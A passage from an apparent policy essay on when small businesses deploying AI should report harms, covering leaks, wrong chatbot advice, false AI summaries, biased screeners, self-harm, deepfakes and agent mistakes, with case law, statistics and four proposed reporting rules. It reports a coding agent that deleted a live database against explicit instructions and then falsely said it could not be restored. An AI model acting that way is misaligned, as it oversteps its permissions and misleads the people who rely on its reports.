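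Only the first two come from the legal definitions, and the GDPR's version of the first is loose, since an honest mistake can count. The other four are practical. A regulator can still demand a report when one of them is missing, but the business will struggle to write it or the recipient will struggle to use it.

Leaked personal data meets all six conditions. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, and it may also have exposed some subscribers' billing details. OpenAI took the service offline, traced the possible billing exposure to 1.2 percent of the subscribers active during a nine-hour window, and wrote to them so they could watch their bank statements. Case D is the same kind of event on a smaller scale, and the shop can find the date, the customer and the leaked address in one transcript.

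The other harms meet fewer of the conditions.

| Harm | Act without authority | Listed object | Date | List of people | Logs | Useful step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked personal data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wrong advice that someone relies on | No | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, if told quickly |
| False statements about third parties | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
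| Biased scoring | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | Rarely |
| Encouragement of self-harm | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly for someone else |
| Dependence on a chatbot | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly for someone else |
| Sexual deepfakes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Mistaken actions by AI agents | Partly | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These are verdicts on a typical case, and some are debatable.

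### Wrong advice

The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt paid CA$1,630.36 for two flights, applied within a week and did not get the discount.

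The wrong answer from Air Canada's chatbot involved no unauthorised act, because the airline had put the chatbot on its website to answer this sort of question. The answer also did not affect anything on a list of protected objects. It can be dated to 11 November 2022, however, and money is an adequate remedy.

Listing the affected people is harder, because other customers may have had the same answer. To find them, the airline would have to search its transcripts, match the conversations to bookings and then guess who had relied on the chatbot. The shop in case C would have to do the same work, although it at least has orders from its 300 customers. The search would miss a visitor who read the invented policy, trusted it and bought the product in another branch.

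On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline therefore knew about the fault, but breach law did not require it to tell anyone else who had booked on the same promise. More than a year later, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay Moffatt CA$812.02, including interest and fees. A short notice in February 2023 might have helped other customers claim too.

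Moffatt also had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so a customer who hadn't saved the answer would have had a much weaker claim.

A case from April 2025 looks even more like case C. Some customers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched computers. The AI that answered the company's support emails attributed the logouts to a new policy of one device per subscription. There was no such policy, and some customers cancelled before the company publicly corrected the mistake. Because the bot answered by email, Cursor could in principle write to everyone who had received the false explanation, whereas the operator of a website chatbot often can't identify its users.

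### False statements about third parties

In case E, the output harms someone who is not part of the conversation and may not use the product. The judgment in LG München I (2026) describes two related Munich publishers who were in this position with Google. On 20 January 2026, a search for one publisher's name and the German word for "scam" produced an AI summary that accused it of subscription traps and of changing its name to avoid detection. Another search six days later produced a different text with new accusations, including unexpected bills after phone calls.

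The system had apparently confused the publishers with other firms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules*, reports that the court found the summaries described connections that appeared in none of the linked sources.

Google published the summaries itself, so there was no unauthorised act. The harm also had no clear date, because the accusations lasted for weeks and their wording changed from one search to the next. A deadline could run from the day Google learned of the problem, but the judgment shows that this day can also be hard to determine. The publishers' lawyers complained by letter and email on 2 February. Google replied the same day that it could not process complaints sent to that email address and pointed them to an online form. On 10 February a search still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

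The victim of a false accusation is easy to identify because the output names them, and in case E the directory has the plumber's phone number in the listing. Affected readers are harder to identify. The directory may know how many people opened the page, but neither it nor the plumber can tell which of them hired someone else as a result.

The court barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so the protections that European law gives to search engines and hosts did not apply. Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). If the reasoning survives the appeal, a trade directory that publishes AI summaries on its own pages will probably find it hard to blame its software supplier. The directory would then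 have a strong reason to fix the text, but it still wouldn't have to tell anyone that the text had been wrong.

False statements about third parties also reach people through institutions. The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI* describes an Atlanta man who spent ten days in jail because a faulty facial recognition match linked him to a handbag theft in Louisiana. Investigators cleared him when they noticed a mole on the real suspect's face. A breach notice would have been pointless because he learned of the match when he was arrested.

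### Biased scoring

Some biased systems follow a crude rule that one person can expose. The OECD mentions a company that paid a six-figure fine because its hiring system excluded women over 55 and men over 60. An applicant can detect that rule by applying twice with different birth dates. A screener that only ranks women somewhat lower, as in case B, still lets many women through, so no single rejection is evidence of bias.

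The main lawsuit about this is against Workday, which sells recruitment software. According to HR Dive (2026), the first plaintiff, Mobley, alleges that he was rejected for more than 100 positions at companies that used Workday's screening tools. In March 2026 a federal judge let the age discrimination claims continue, but nobody has proved that the software is biased. Workday denies the allegations and says that its tools are not trained to use or identify characteristics such as race, age or disability.

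For a small deployer, the most interesting part of the case is that the plaintiffs sued the software supplier, Workday. In 2025 the court let applicants bring their age claims together for now, even though they had applied for different jobs at different companies, and each company may have used the software in its own way (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The applicants allegedly had the supplier in common. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* quotes the court's description of a "unified policy", the use of Workday's recommendation system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants.

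### Why one agency can't see the bias

Suppose the agency in case B has run CVs from 50 men and 50 women through its screener, which selects 10 of the men and 6 of the women. The selection rates are 20 percent for men and 12 percent for women, so the women's rate is 0.6 times the men's.

The best-known American measure is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines by the EEOC (2024), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the authorities generally treat that as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the procedure disadvantages the group. A ratio of 0.6 is well below 0.8, so the agency seems to have a problem.

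The same guidelines make an exception for differences that rest on small numbers and are not statistically significant. The usual check compares the gap between the two rates with its standard error, which is the size of gap that luck alone typically produces. The agency selected 16 of 100 people overall, so the calculation is:

- Standard error: √(0.16 × 0.84 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 0.073
- z: (0.20 − 0.12) / 0.073 ≈ 1.1

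By convention, a gap counts as statistically significant when z reaches about 2. With a z of 1.1, a fair screener would produce a gap at least this large more than a quarter of the time. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better, puts that chance at about 41 percent. Two more women on the list would have raised the ratio to 0.8 and satisfied the guideline.

The four-fifths rule is a poor warning sign at this scale. A fair screener with a 16 percent selection rate for everyone would violate it, in one direction or the other, in more than half of batches of 100. *An Analysis of the EEOCC “Four-Fifths” Rule* concludes that the rule misses many cases of discrimination and wrongly flags fair practices a substantial part of the time.

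Now suppose the supplier serves 200 agencies like this one, each with the same figures.

| Data | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agency, 100 CVs | 10 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| One agency, 500 CVs | 50 of 250 | 30 of 250 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| 200 agencies, 100 CVs each | 2,000 of 10,000 | 1,200 of 10,000 | 0.6 | 15.4 |

The gap is identical in every row, but the standard error shrinks as the numbers grow. A z of 15 is far too large to attribute to chance. When an employer's own numbers are too small to be reliable, the guidelines permit evidence from a longer period or from the same procedure in similar circumstances "elsewhere".

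The middle row shows that an agency screening about 500 people a year could detect the bias on its own in under a year, if the gap stayed this large and the agency kept count. It could not detect a smaller gap that quickly. If the screener selected 20 percent of men and 17 percent of women, the ratio would be 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule, and a full year of the agency's data would give a z of only 0.9. The supplier's data for the same year would give a z of about 12. About 1,500 of the 50,000 women the 200 agencies screened would have missed a place on a list because of the gap.

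Adding up numbers across agencies can also mislead. Suppose a warehouse recruiter selects 40 percent of 80 men and 40 percent of 20 women, while an office recruiter selects 10 percent of 20 men and 10 percent of 80 women. Together they select 34 of 100 men and 16 of 100 women, so the women's selection rate is 0.47 times the men's, although each agency selects men and women at the same rate. A competent supplier would compare men with women within each agency before combining the results. This makes no difference in the example with 200 agencies, because every agency there has equal numbers of men and women.

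The supplier also needs to know who is a man and who is a woman. If it never collects that information, whether by policy or on privacy lawyers' advice, nobody in the chain can detect the pattern. The American guidelines instead require the employer to keep the records, and let the authorities infer adverse impact from missing records if the employer already has too few people from the group.

That protection may soon disappear. The EEOC sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Ogletree, an employment law firm, reports that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. The federal government's personnel office, OPM, has already removed the guidelines from its hiring regulations, after the Justice Department called them unlawful in an opinion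 of 9 June 2026. Without the guidelines, American employers could still do the same calculation, but they would have less reason to.

Biased scoring fits the six conditions worst of all. The harm has no date, because it builds up over months. The agency can list every woman who applied but can't tell which of them lost out. Logs exist, but they are spread over 200 businesses until the supplier combines them. Sidhu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about diffuse harms in general, which providers and deployers may be unable to detect without reports from the people affected, though even those reports help little with hidden bias.

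### Self-harm and dependence

Adam Raine, the teenager after whom California named SB 1119, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in the autumn of 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents learned what he had been writing to the chatbot only when they looked through his phone after his death. Their lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 messages in the conversations for self-harm content. OpenAI denies responsibility.

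If the complaint is right about the flags, both the logs and the warning signs existed. One account holder was at risk, and each message was timestamped. The case meets more of the practical conditions than any other harm here except leaks and agents' mistakes. It fails the two legal conditions because the chatbot was talking to its intended user and no protected data was exposed.

A breach notice goes to the person whose data leaked, because that person can act on it. But a teenager who is thinking about suicide is not helped by a letter from a tutoring company admitting that its bot encouraged him. Somebody else has to act, such as a parent, a doctor or a crisis service, and the company in case F may have no contact details for any of them.

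Dependence is even harder for these rules to handle. Suppose a lonely customer of a small companionship app talks to its bot for six hours a day and gradually stops seeing friends. Every message may be kind and harmless, and the customer would probably be annoyed to be told they had been harmed. Dependence may be the only harm for which it makes no sense to ask when the incident began or ended. A monthly figure for very heavy use would be more informative than an incident report.

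Harmful outputs can also go unnoticed in logs. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. Those were mostly technical services monitored by professional staff. A tutoring company with four employees will presumably catch less, and reading teenagers' private conversations to catch more would reduce their privacy.

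### Sexual deepfakes

Wei and Heim include explicit deepfakes among the recent harms from general-purpose AI. Around New Year 2026, users of X had its chatbot, Grok, turn ordinary photographs of women into sexualised images on a large scale, and anyone on the site could see them. A small deployer could cause the same harm without meaning to. For example, a clothes shop's virtual fitting room changes what people in photographs are wearing, and some users will upload a photograph of a classmate.

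Whether anyone acted without authority depends on whose permission counts. The user had an account and used the tool as the software allowed, although this broke the shop's terms. The woman in the photograph agreed to nothing. Breach law concerns permission to enter a system or read a file, not her consent. A photograph of an identifiable woman is personal data in Europe, but the user brought it in, and the shop didn't lose or disclose it.

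The shop usually can't list the people affected. It has the user's email address and an image of someone it can't identify, and searching for her face to identify her would be another intrusion. The victim often finds out first, from a friend or schoolmate, and has to tell the shop, whereas in case D the shop knows exactly whose data leaked and the victim knows nothing.

She can use the information to ask websites to take the image down, go to the police, and warn her school or employer. She mainly needs the shop to have a contact address that somebody reads and to answer her the same day.

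### Mistaken actions by AI agents

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as booking appointments or editing files, as well as write text. Wei and Heim list a case in which AI accidentally deleted all of a company's code. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent made by the company Replit when it wiped his project's live database, even though he had told it to make no more changes. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin restored it.

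Apart from leaks, data deletion by an AI agent is the harm that fits breach rules best. The deletion can be timed to the second, the logs record each command, and restoring a backup helps a lot. It may also meet the GDPR's definition of a breach, which includes the accidental destruction or loss of personal data. A salon whose booking agent deletes the customer list may therefore have a breach to record and possibly to report.

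If the same agent cancels Thursday's appointments by mistake, no data is lost and the salon has no breach. It also isn't obvious that the agent acted without authority, since it had permission to change the calendar. A definition based on who may have access doesn't cover mistakes made by an agent that already has it.

The incident report shouldn't rely on the agent's own account, as Lemkin's experience shows. A small deployer that asks its agent what went wrong may get a confident but false answer, so it should save the log first.

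### When the notice does the harm

Some notices about AI outputs can hurt the people they are supposed to protect, whereas a notice about a leaked password hurts only the company that sends it.

A false accusation is the clearest example. Suppose the directory in case E emails everyone who visited the plumber's page to explain that, contrary to its summary, he has no conviction for fraud. Most of them had probably never read the summary or had forgotten it. The email puts his name next to the word "fraud" for all of them, and some will remember the association but not the correction.

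Something similar happened to the Munich publishers. After they complained, some searches produced new summaries warning readers not to confuse the publisher with a similar "dubious" company. The warning worked as a correction, whether or not it was meant as one, but it still put the publisher's name next to an accusation. The published judgment in the publishers' favour omits their names from much of its text, but it also repeats the accusations by reproducing the offending summaries.

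The directory should therefore tell the plumber first, remove the sentence, and let him decide whether anyone else hears about it. He may want a correction sent to a particular customer, or he may want no one else told. Breach law has no such step because it is written on the assumption that the affected person is also the one who needs the notice.

A vague notice about bias can hurt the people who receive it. If the agency wrote to the 44 women it rejected in the example above, it could tell them only that its screener might have ranked them unfairly. At the men's selection rate, about four more women would have been selected, so about 40 of the 44 would still have been rejected, and the agency can't tell which. Each woman would learn that she had perhaps a one-in-eleven chance of having been wronged, which is worth knowing if the agency offers to look at her CV again but is otherwise mostly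 upsetting.

An alert to parents can protect a teenager, but it can also expose something he has told nobody at home, such as being gay or being afraid of his father. A woman may be distressed to learn that someone altered her image, even if the shop deleted the picture before anyone else saw it. Any report should describe such an image rather than attach it, since passing on a sexual image of a child can itself be a crime.

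These concerns don't justify leaving regulators uninformed. The harm comes from showing names and accusations to people who didn't need to see them, and a confidential report to an authority can leave out the plumber's name.

### Doesn't the GDPR already test for harm?

A European lawyer might object that the GDPR already covers all of this, because a business has to ask whether a breach puts people's "rights and freedoms" at risk. The regulation's preamble lists discrimination, financial loss and damage to reputation, which are the harms in cases B, C and E, among the possible results of a breach.

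However, the risk test applies only once there has been a breach, and in those three cases there isn't one. The plumber faces a serious risk to his reputation, but the directory never gets as far as assessing it.

If an authority stretched "security" to include the accuracy of what a system writes, the rules would cover case E. But every misspelt surname in a customer file would also become a breach, and case C, where the false information is about a refund policy, would still not be covered. The plumber can use the GDPR's separate rule on accuracy to demand a correction once he finds the sentence, but the directory has no duty to tell him that it exists.

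The objection is partly right, because European authorities have spent years deciding how serious a loss of reputation or money is. Someone drafting a rule for AI harms could borrow their list without the requirement for a breach.

### Aren't these ordinary wrongs?

The other objection is that harmful outputs are not new and courts already know how to handle them. Courts treat bad advice as negligence, false accusations as defamation, biased tests as discrimination and faulty products as a matter of product liability. On this view, a reporting duty would only add paperwork.

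*Moffatt* is good evidence for this view. The tribunal needed no special law on AI and applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the company owed the customer a duty of care, carelessly made an untrue statement, and caused a loss when the customer reasonably relied on it. The tribunal called Air Canada's argument that it was not liable for its chatbot's statements "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

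But a lawsuit starts with somebody who knows that something went wrong, has proof, and has lost enough to make suing worthwhile. Moffatt met all three conditions. Very few of the customers in case C would sue for $40, and the women in case B don't know they have anything to sue about. Courts also deal with the claim in front of them, so the tribunal had no reason to ask how many other travellers had read the same sentence about the 90 days, and it ordered payment to one person.

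Lawsuits can also be too slow. The Munich publishers had lawyers and moved fast, but their injunction still came about four months after the first search. That is far too long to leave a clinic's chatbot telling people with chest pain to wait.

The comparison with product defects works against the objection. Defects are among the things that laws most often require businesses to report, even though injured customers can sue. Makers of pacemakers and cars have to report them. American consumer product law also requires retailers, as well as manufacturers, to report dangerous goods, so a shop may already have to report a toaster that starts fires.

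When one customer has a screenshot and the company pays promptly, the objection is right, and a report to a regulator would add very little.

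## Four possible reporting rules for small deployers

A shop that refunds a misled customer the same day has little to tell a regulator. A clinic whose chatbot keeps telling people with chest pain to wait has a lot to tell somebody. Lawmakers could separate the two in many ways, but most of the realistic options are versions of four rules:

1. The serious-harm rule. A deployer reports to a regulator within 15 days of learning that somebody has suffered serious harm and that its AI system is reasonably likely to have caused it.
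2. The hazard rule. A deployer reports everything the serious-harm rule covers, plus any output that could plausibly lead to serious harm and any malfunction that happens three times.
3. The tiered rule. A deployer reports deaths to a regulator and other serious harm to its provider. It puts everything else in a log and sends the regulator a summary once a year.
4. The voluntary rule. Firms with fewer than 50 staff have no duty to report, but the regulator runs a channel they can use if they want to.

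All four rules define "serious harm" as death, an injury or illness that needs hospital treatment, unlawful discrimination, or a total loss of at least $10,000 from one fault. The numbers are placeholders, though 15 days is the AI Act's usual reporting deadline for providers. None of the four would replace duties under other laws, such as the GDPR notice in case D.

### The six cases under each rule

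The table has no column for the voluntary rule because every report under it is optional.

| Case | Serious-harm rule | Hazard rule | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbot tells patient with chest pain to wait | Report | Report | Tell the provider, and the regulator if the patient dies |
| B: screener ranks women lower | Report, once the agency knows | Report, perhaps on suspicion alone | Tell the provider, once the agency knows |
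| C: bot invents a refund policy | Report | Report | Tell the provider |
| D: bot shows another customer's orders | No report | Report if the leak could endanger the customer | Log |
| E: summary invents a fraud conviction | No report, unless the plumber loses $10,000 of work | Report if he could lose that much | Log, unless he loses $10,000 of work |
| F: tutoring bot encourages self-harm | No report | Report | Log |

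The serious-harm rule works well for case A. The clinic knows that the patient had chest pain, that the bot advised waiting and that the patient ended up in hospital, which is probably enough to establish a reasonable likelihood without a cardiologist's opinion. Case C is reportable only because $12,000 is above the $10,000 threshold, and the shop would have nothing to report if the drafters had chosen $15,000.

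The hazard rule covers all six cases, but it also covers much else. A booking bot that prints every reply twice would become reportable on its third reply. In case B, an agency that selected 10 of 50 men and 6 of 50 women might feel obliged to report a gap that could easily be due to chance.

The tiered rule sends cases A, B and C to the company that can fix the fault, but its result in case F is the worst in the table, because a message encouraging a teenager's self-harm would stay in a log until the yearly summary. Drafters could fix this by sending any threat to life straight to the provider, even if no one has been hurt.

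*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for reporting an event before any harm occurs: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and the result. Its precedent is the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report a single case of smallpox. Case F arguably meets all three conditions, since the company can see the messages but only the family can see the teenager.

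They also wrote eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs international attention and applied them to ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three were discarded, including an alleged plot to make the poison ricin. The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events and less well on harms that are small individually but large in total. X's chatbot Grok, for example, made about 6,700 sexualised images of women an hour at the peak. Each image might score 2 or 3 on a five-point severity scale, and all of them together 4 or 5.

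Their solution is to group incidents that share a root cause, as EU law already requires banks to do with computer failures. Under the serious-harm rule, the provider or the regulator would have to group them, because a single shop sees only its own customers.

Some harms, such as dependence on a chatbot, have no separate events to group. For these, Gomez and colleagues suggest watching for an abnormal change in the rate, as banks do with fraud losses. Small firms would have to be careful with this, because small counts vary a lot by chance. An app that averages two complaints a month will get four or more in about one month in seven, but nine in a month would be very unlikely by chance.

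### How many reports each rule would produce

Suppose a country has 100,000 small deployers and each learns of 20 harmful outputs a year, for a total of 2 million. If one in 1,000 is serious, there are 2,000 serious outputs a year.

Those three figures are invented, and the rest of the calculation needs four more. Suppose one in ten harmful outputs counts as a hazard or a repeated malfunction, one in 50 serious harms is a death, and an official takes 20 minutes to read a report and works 1,600 hours a year.

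| Rule | Reports to the regulator each year | Officials needed to read them |
|---|---|---|
| Serious-harm rule | 2,000 | 0.4 |
| Hazard rule, if deployers judge hazards correctly | 200,000 | 42 |
| Hazard rule, if deployers report everything to be safe | 2,000,000 | 417 |
| Tiered rule | 40 deaths and 100,000 summaries | 21 |

The hazard rule's third-row figure is at least as likely as its second. A receptionist who can't tell whether an answer "could plausibly" hurt someone will report either everything or nothing. The FDA receives roughly two million device reports a year, so a regulator could handle that many. But Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers send 90 percent of the reports in the FDA's central database, and manufacturers have staff to file them.

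The tiered rule produces fifty times as much paperwork as the serious-harm rule, nearly all of it yearly summaries. The extra volume is manageable if the summary is a short form with numbers in fixed boxes, because software can add up the numbers and nobody has to read 100,000 forms. Under the same assumptions, another 1,960 reports would go to providers.

Software also makes the hazard rule less work for the regulator than it would have been a few years ago. *AI Incident Reporting Framework for India* (Raju and Ravindran, 2025), a discussion paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, suggests using AI models to classify and prioritise incoming reports. A model can sort two million short reports, but it can't supply facts that the reporters left out. It also doesn't reduce the deployers' work. At 15 minutes a report, 20 reports would take each business five hours a year, or 500,000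 hours across the country.

The weakest assumption is how many of these outputs a deployer learns of. A shop that never reads its bot's transcripts and hides its email address might learn of none. The share of outputs that are serious is also a guess. The serious-harm rule would bring in 20,000 reports if that share is one in 100, but only 200 if it is one in 10,000.

The 2,000 serious reports would work out to one every fifty years for the average deployer. Hardly any owner would have filed one before, and most would have forgotten the duty by the time it applied to them. Whatever the rule, small firms would need a staffed phone line to call.

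As with device reports, raw counts will mislead unless the regulator knows how much people use each system. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, point out that a rise in reports can mean more danger, more use or more press attention. They compared two sources on self-driving cars. The AI Incident Database, which depends largely on the press, recorded 75 incidents over 128 months. The average delay before a report was 170 days, and 57 percent of months had no incidents. California requires companies testing these cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also has records of the miles they drive, so researchers can calculate a rate. A small deployer's yearly summary should therefore include the number of conversations, since a bot that gives twelve wrong answers in 400 conversations is bad, but one that gives twelve in 40,000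 may be fairly good.

### What researchers propose for deployers

Wei and Heim break the design of a reporting system into seven choices:

1. its goal, which is either learning or accountability
2. who sends reports and who receives them
3. whether it covers safety, rights or security
4. how close to harm an event must come
5. whether reporting is mandatory
6. who finds out the reporter's identity
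7. what happens after a report arrives

The four rules settle most of these but leave the last two open. Those two may matter more to a worried clinic owner than the definition of serious harm.

Wei and Heim also describe layered systems, in which local bodies collect minor reports and pass on only the generally useful ones. The United States does this with pesticide poisonings, and international nuclear reporting generally requires a country to have a national system before it can join. The tiered rule works the same way, with the provider as the lower layer. But a provider, unlike a state health department, has a commercial reason to pass on less than it should.

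Dixon and Frase would not accept the voluntary rule, because they want governments to combine mandatory reporting with voluntary reports and reports from the public. The voluntary reports would cover incidents that the mandatory ones leave out. They say lawmakers must define the covered incidents by type of harm, scale and kind of organisation, to keep the duty proportionate. That leaves room for a lighter duty on small firms, though they don't specify one.

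CSET, the Georgetown University think tank that published their argument, followed it in 2025 with a template for mandatory reports. The template covers the type of incident, the nature and severity of the harm, technical data, who was affected, and the context. The clinic in case A could provide everything except the technical data, which according to Sidhu and colleagues includes model cards and datasheets. Developers use these documents to describe a model and its training data, and few clinic owners will have heard of them.

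Sidhu and colleagues' proposal is more suitable. It limits a first report to what the reporter can reasonably provide: the system's identity, how the business was using it, the main type of harm, a rough estimate of the harm's size, and suspected causes. The reporter marks each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and the receiving body issues a reference number so that later reports can add to the first. A clinic that didn't know the cause could mark it as unknown and finish the report in ten minutes.

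Raju and Ravindran would require developers, providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report all incidents, and let those with low- and medium-risk systems report voluntarily. Even a two-person clinic would have to report incidents involving its triage bot, while a supermarket chain could choose whether to report those involving its recipe bot. India has no such risk classification yet, as they acknowledge, so the rule cannot be applied for now. They would also accept reports in regional languages and through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, which would probably bring in more small businesses than any change to the definitions.

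Governments also have to choose between creating a new channel for AI reports and using an existing one. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) contrasts the EU, which builds new channels, with countries such as South Korea. Korea's general AI law has no reporting channel, but financial firms there must use their supervisor's existing incident system to report AI incidents that could threaten the wider financial system. An existing channel suits a small deployer that already has a regulator. The clinic, for example, already knows its health authority. The shop in case C and the directory in case E have no such regulator, so without a new channel they would have nowhere to report.

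### The argument for exempting small firms

The argument for the voluntary rule has four premises, each partly true: reporting burdens small firms more than it is worth, their owners don't know why the system failed, most of their reports would be uninformative, and fear of lawsuits would make them hide failures anyway.

The premise about the reporting burden is stronger than it first looks, because every business has to know the rule even if it writes only one report every fifty years. If each of the 100,000 deployers spends an hour a year on that, the total is 100,000 hours for 2,000 reports, or 50 hours per report. That is reasonable for an incident that puts a patient in hospital, but hard to defend for one in which an AI system invents a refund policy.

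Still, the calculation supports an exemption by type of use, not by number of staff. Suppose 20,000 of the deployers work in health care, hiring, lending or services for children, and 1,500 of the 2,000 serious harms happen there. A duty on those firms alone would take about 13 hours of work per report and would lose a quarter of the reports. A smaller staff doesn't mean less harm. Two people can run a tutoring app with 200,000 users, and the teenager in case F is in as much danger from their bot as from a large company's.

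American device law requires hospitals to report incidents even though, like small deployers, they don't know the causes. In case A, the provider's transcript might end with the patient typing "ok thanks", and only the clinic hears about the ambulance. *The Law of Stop*, a 2026 article on the governance of AI agents, argues more generally that deployers' records may reveal failures the provider's tests did not anticipate.

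The best evidence for the noise premise comes from Raju and Ravindran, who observe that frontline deployers and users often lack the knowledge to recognise or classify an AI incident, which leads to missed and mislabelled reports. This is a serious objection to the hazard rule but a much weaker one to the serious-harm rule, because a receptionist can recognise a hospital admission. The amount of noise depends mainly on the reporting threshold, and a voluntary channel has none.

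Fear of liability is the premise the voluntary rule addresses least. Exempting the clinic from a duty to report doesn't protect it if it chooses to report, and the patient's lawyer can ask for a voluntary report as easily as a mandatory one. The clinic's own lawyer would probably advise against reporting, but couldn't do so under a mandatory rule. A duty to report can therefore give some protection to an owner who wants to be honest.

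Evidence from hospitals suggests that a voluntary channel would receive few reports. Dixon and Frase compare two American systems. New York's mandatory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, an accreditation body, received 176 reports from the state, 1.6 percent as many. At that rate, 2,000 serious harms would produce 32 reports. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the voluntary system was for the gravest events and the mandatory one covered more. But even at ten times that rate, a voluntary channel would miss most serious harm.

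They also credit New York's reports with improving safety. After the state used them to write new procedures, operations on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body fell from 25 in 2002 to 17 in 2003. A drop that size could easily be luck, so it is weak evidence that mandatory reporting prevents harm. There is much stronger evidence that mandatory reporting increases the number of reports.

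If small deployers are exempt, relying on providers to report instead works only if the provider learns of the harm and is willing to disclose it. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers of other products have used confidential settlements and court orders to keep defects from the public. A chatbot company that hears from one exempt clinic and has no reporting duty can fix the bot without disclosing the problem, or leave it unfixed. An exemption for small deployers is safest where providers have a strict duty to report, and most of the providers in the six cases currently have no such duty.

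### Noticing a failure in the first place

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's internal records from June 2020 to February 2024. Sidhu and colleagues take from it the figure that people reported 38.3 percent of generative AI incidents before any monitor did. For Microsoft's other cloud services, the figure was 13.7 percent. False alarms were also more common for generative AI, at 11.0 percent against 3.8 percent.

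Part of the gap arose because almost half of the AI services (45.9 percent) were still in development or preview, and engineers had often adapted their monitors from ones built for other kinds of software. But Chen and colleagues also found that users often spotted invalid outputs, the type of failure closest to the six cases. A monitor detects when a server stops responding, but a confident paragraph about a refund policy that doesn't exist looks like a normal reply. The data are from one company and end almost three years ago, so current monitors may do better.

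Sidhu and colleagues describe several layers of checks that providers now run. Filters screen messages as they pass, slower classifiers recheck anything flagged, and other software periodically reviews the stored logs. These checks have a good chance of catching case F, because a message that encourages self-harm is dangerous in any app, but almost no chance of catching case C, because the provider doesn't know the shop's real refund policy.

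Most small deployers will learn of failures from complaints, so the cheapest way to detect them is a visible "report a problem" link to an inbox somebody reads. Reading a random sample of transcripts will usually miss rare failures. If a bot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation in 1,000, someone who reads 50 transcripts a month has about a 5 percent chance of seeing one. If the fault affects one conversation in 50, the chance rises to about 64 percent. The clinic would do better to search every transcript for "chest", "bleeding" and "suicide" and read only the matches.

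Neither complaints nor keywords will find the bias in case B, which usually shows up only when the provider pools many agencies' figures.

A log that a small firm could realistically keep has five entries for each failure:

1. the date and the name of the product
2. what the system wrote or did, copied from the transcript
3. who was affected, as far as anyone knows, and what happened to them
4. what the business did about it, and when it told the provider
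5. how many conversations or decisions the system handled that month

An owner can keep this log in a spreadsheet. The copied transcript is the most important part, since providers may delete or change theirs, but it is also risky to keep because it may contain a patient's symptoms or a teenager's private thoughts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that removing names isn't enough, as researchers have identified people from supposedly anonymous data. Keeping the full text only for logged failures, and deleting ordinary conversations after six months, the period the AI Act sets for high-risk systems, would limit the damage if someone stole the laptop.

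The law then has to define when the business knew about an incident. If only the transcripts staff have read count, owners are rewarded for not looking. If every stored transcript counts, a hairdresser would be responsible for thousands of messages nobody has opened.

A workable rule between these would treat a business as knowing about a complaint when any staff member reads it, or five working days after it arrives at the published address, whichever comes first. If the daughter of the patient in case A emails the clinic on the evening of Friday 5 February 2027 and the receptionist reads it on Monday, the 15 days end on 23 February. If nobody opens the inbox for a month, the clinic would be treated as knowing on 12 February and would have until 27 February. Unread transcripts wouldn't count as knowledge, so the clinic would have no reason to stop storing them.

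Automated alerts are harder to classify. Alerts that are wrong one time in nine, as Microsoft's were, shouldn't count as knowledge by themselves. A business that switches alerts on and never opens them is in much the same position as one that ignores its inbox, and the same five days could apply. That might lead very small firms to leave alerts off, which would be a bad result. Lawmakers could avoid it by making the provider, which already runs the monitors, responsible for acting on alerts about danger to life.

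### Protections for those who report

Owners who expect to suffer for reporting an incident will not report it, and some will stop keeping records. Wei and Heim cite work on companies that document less because they fear their incident records will be used in court. A reporting rule without protections could therefore leave regulators with less evidence than before.

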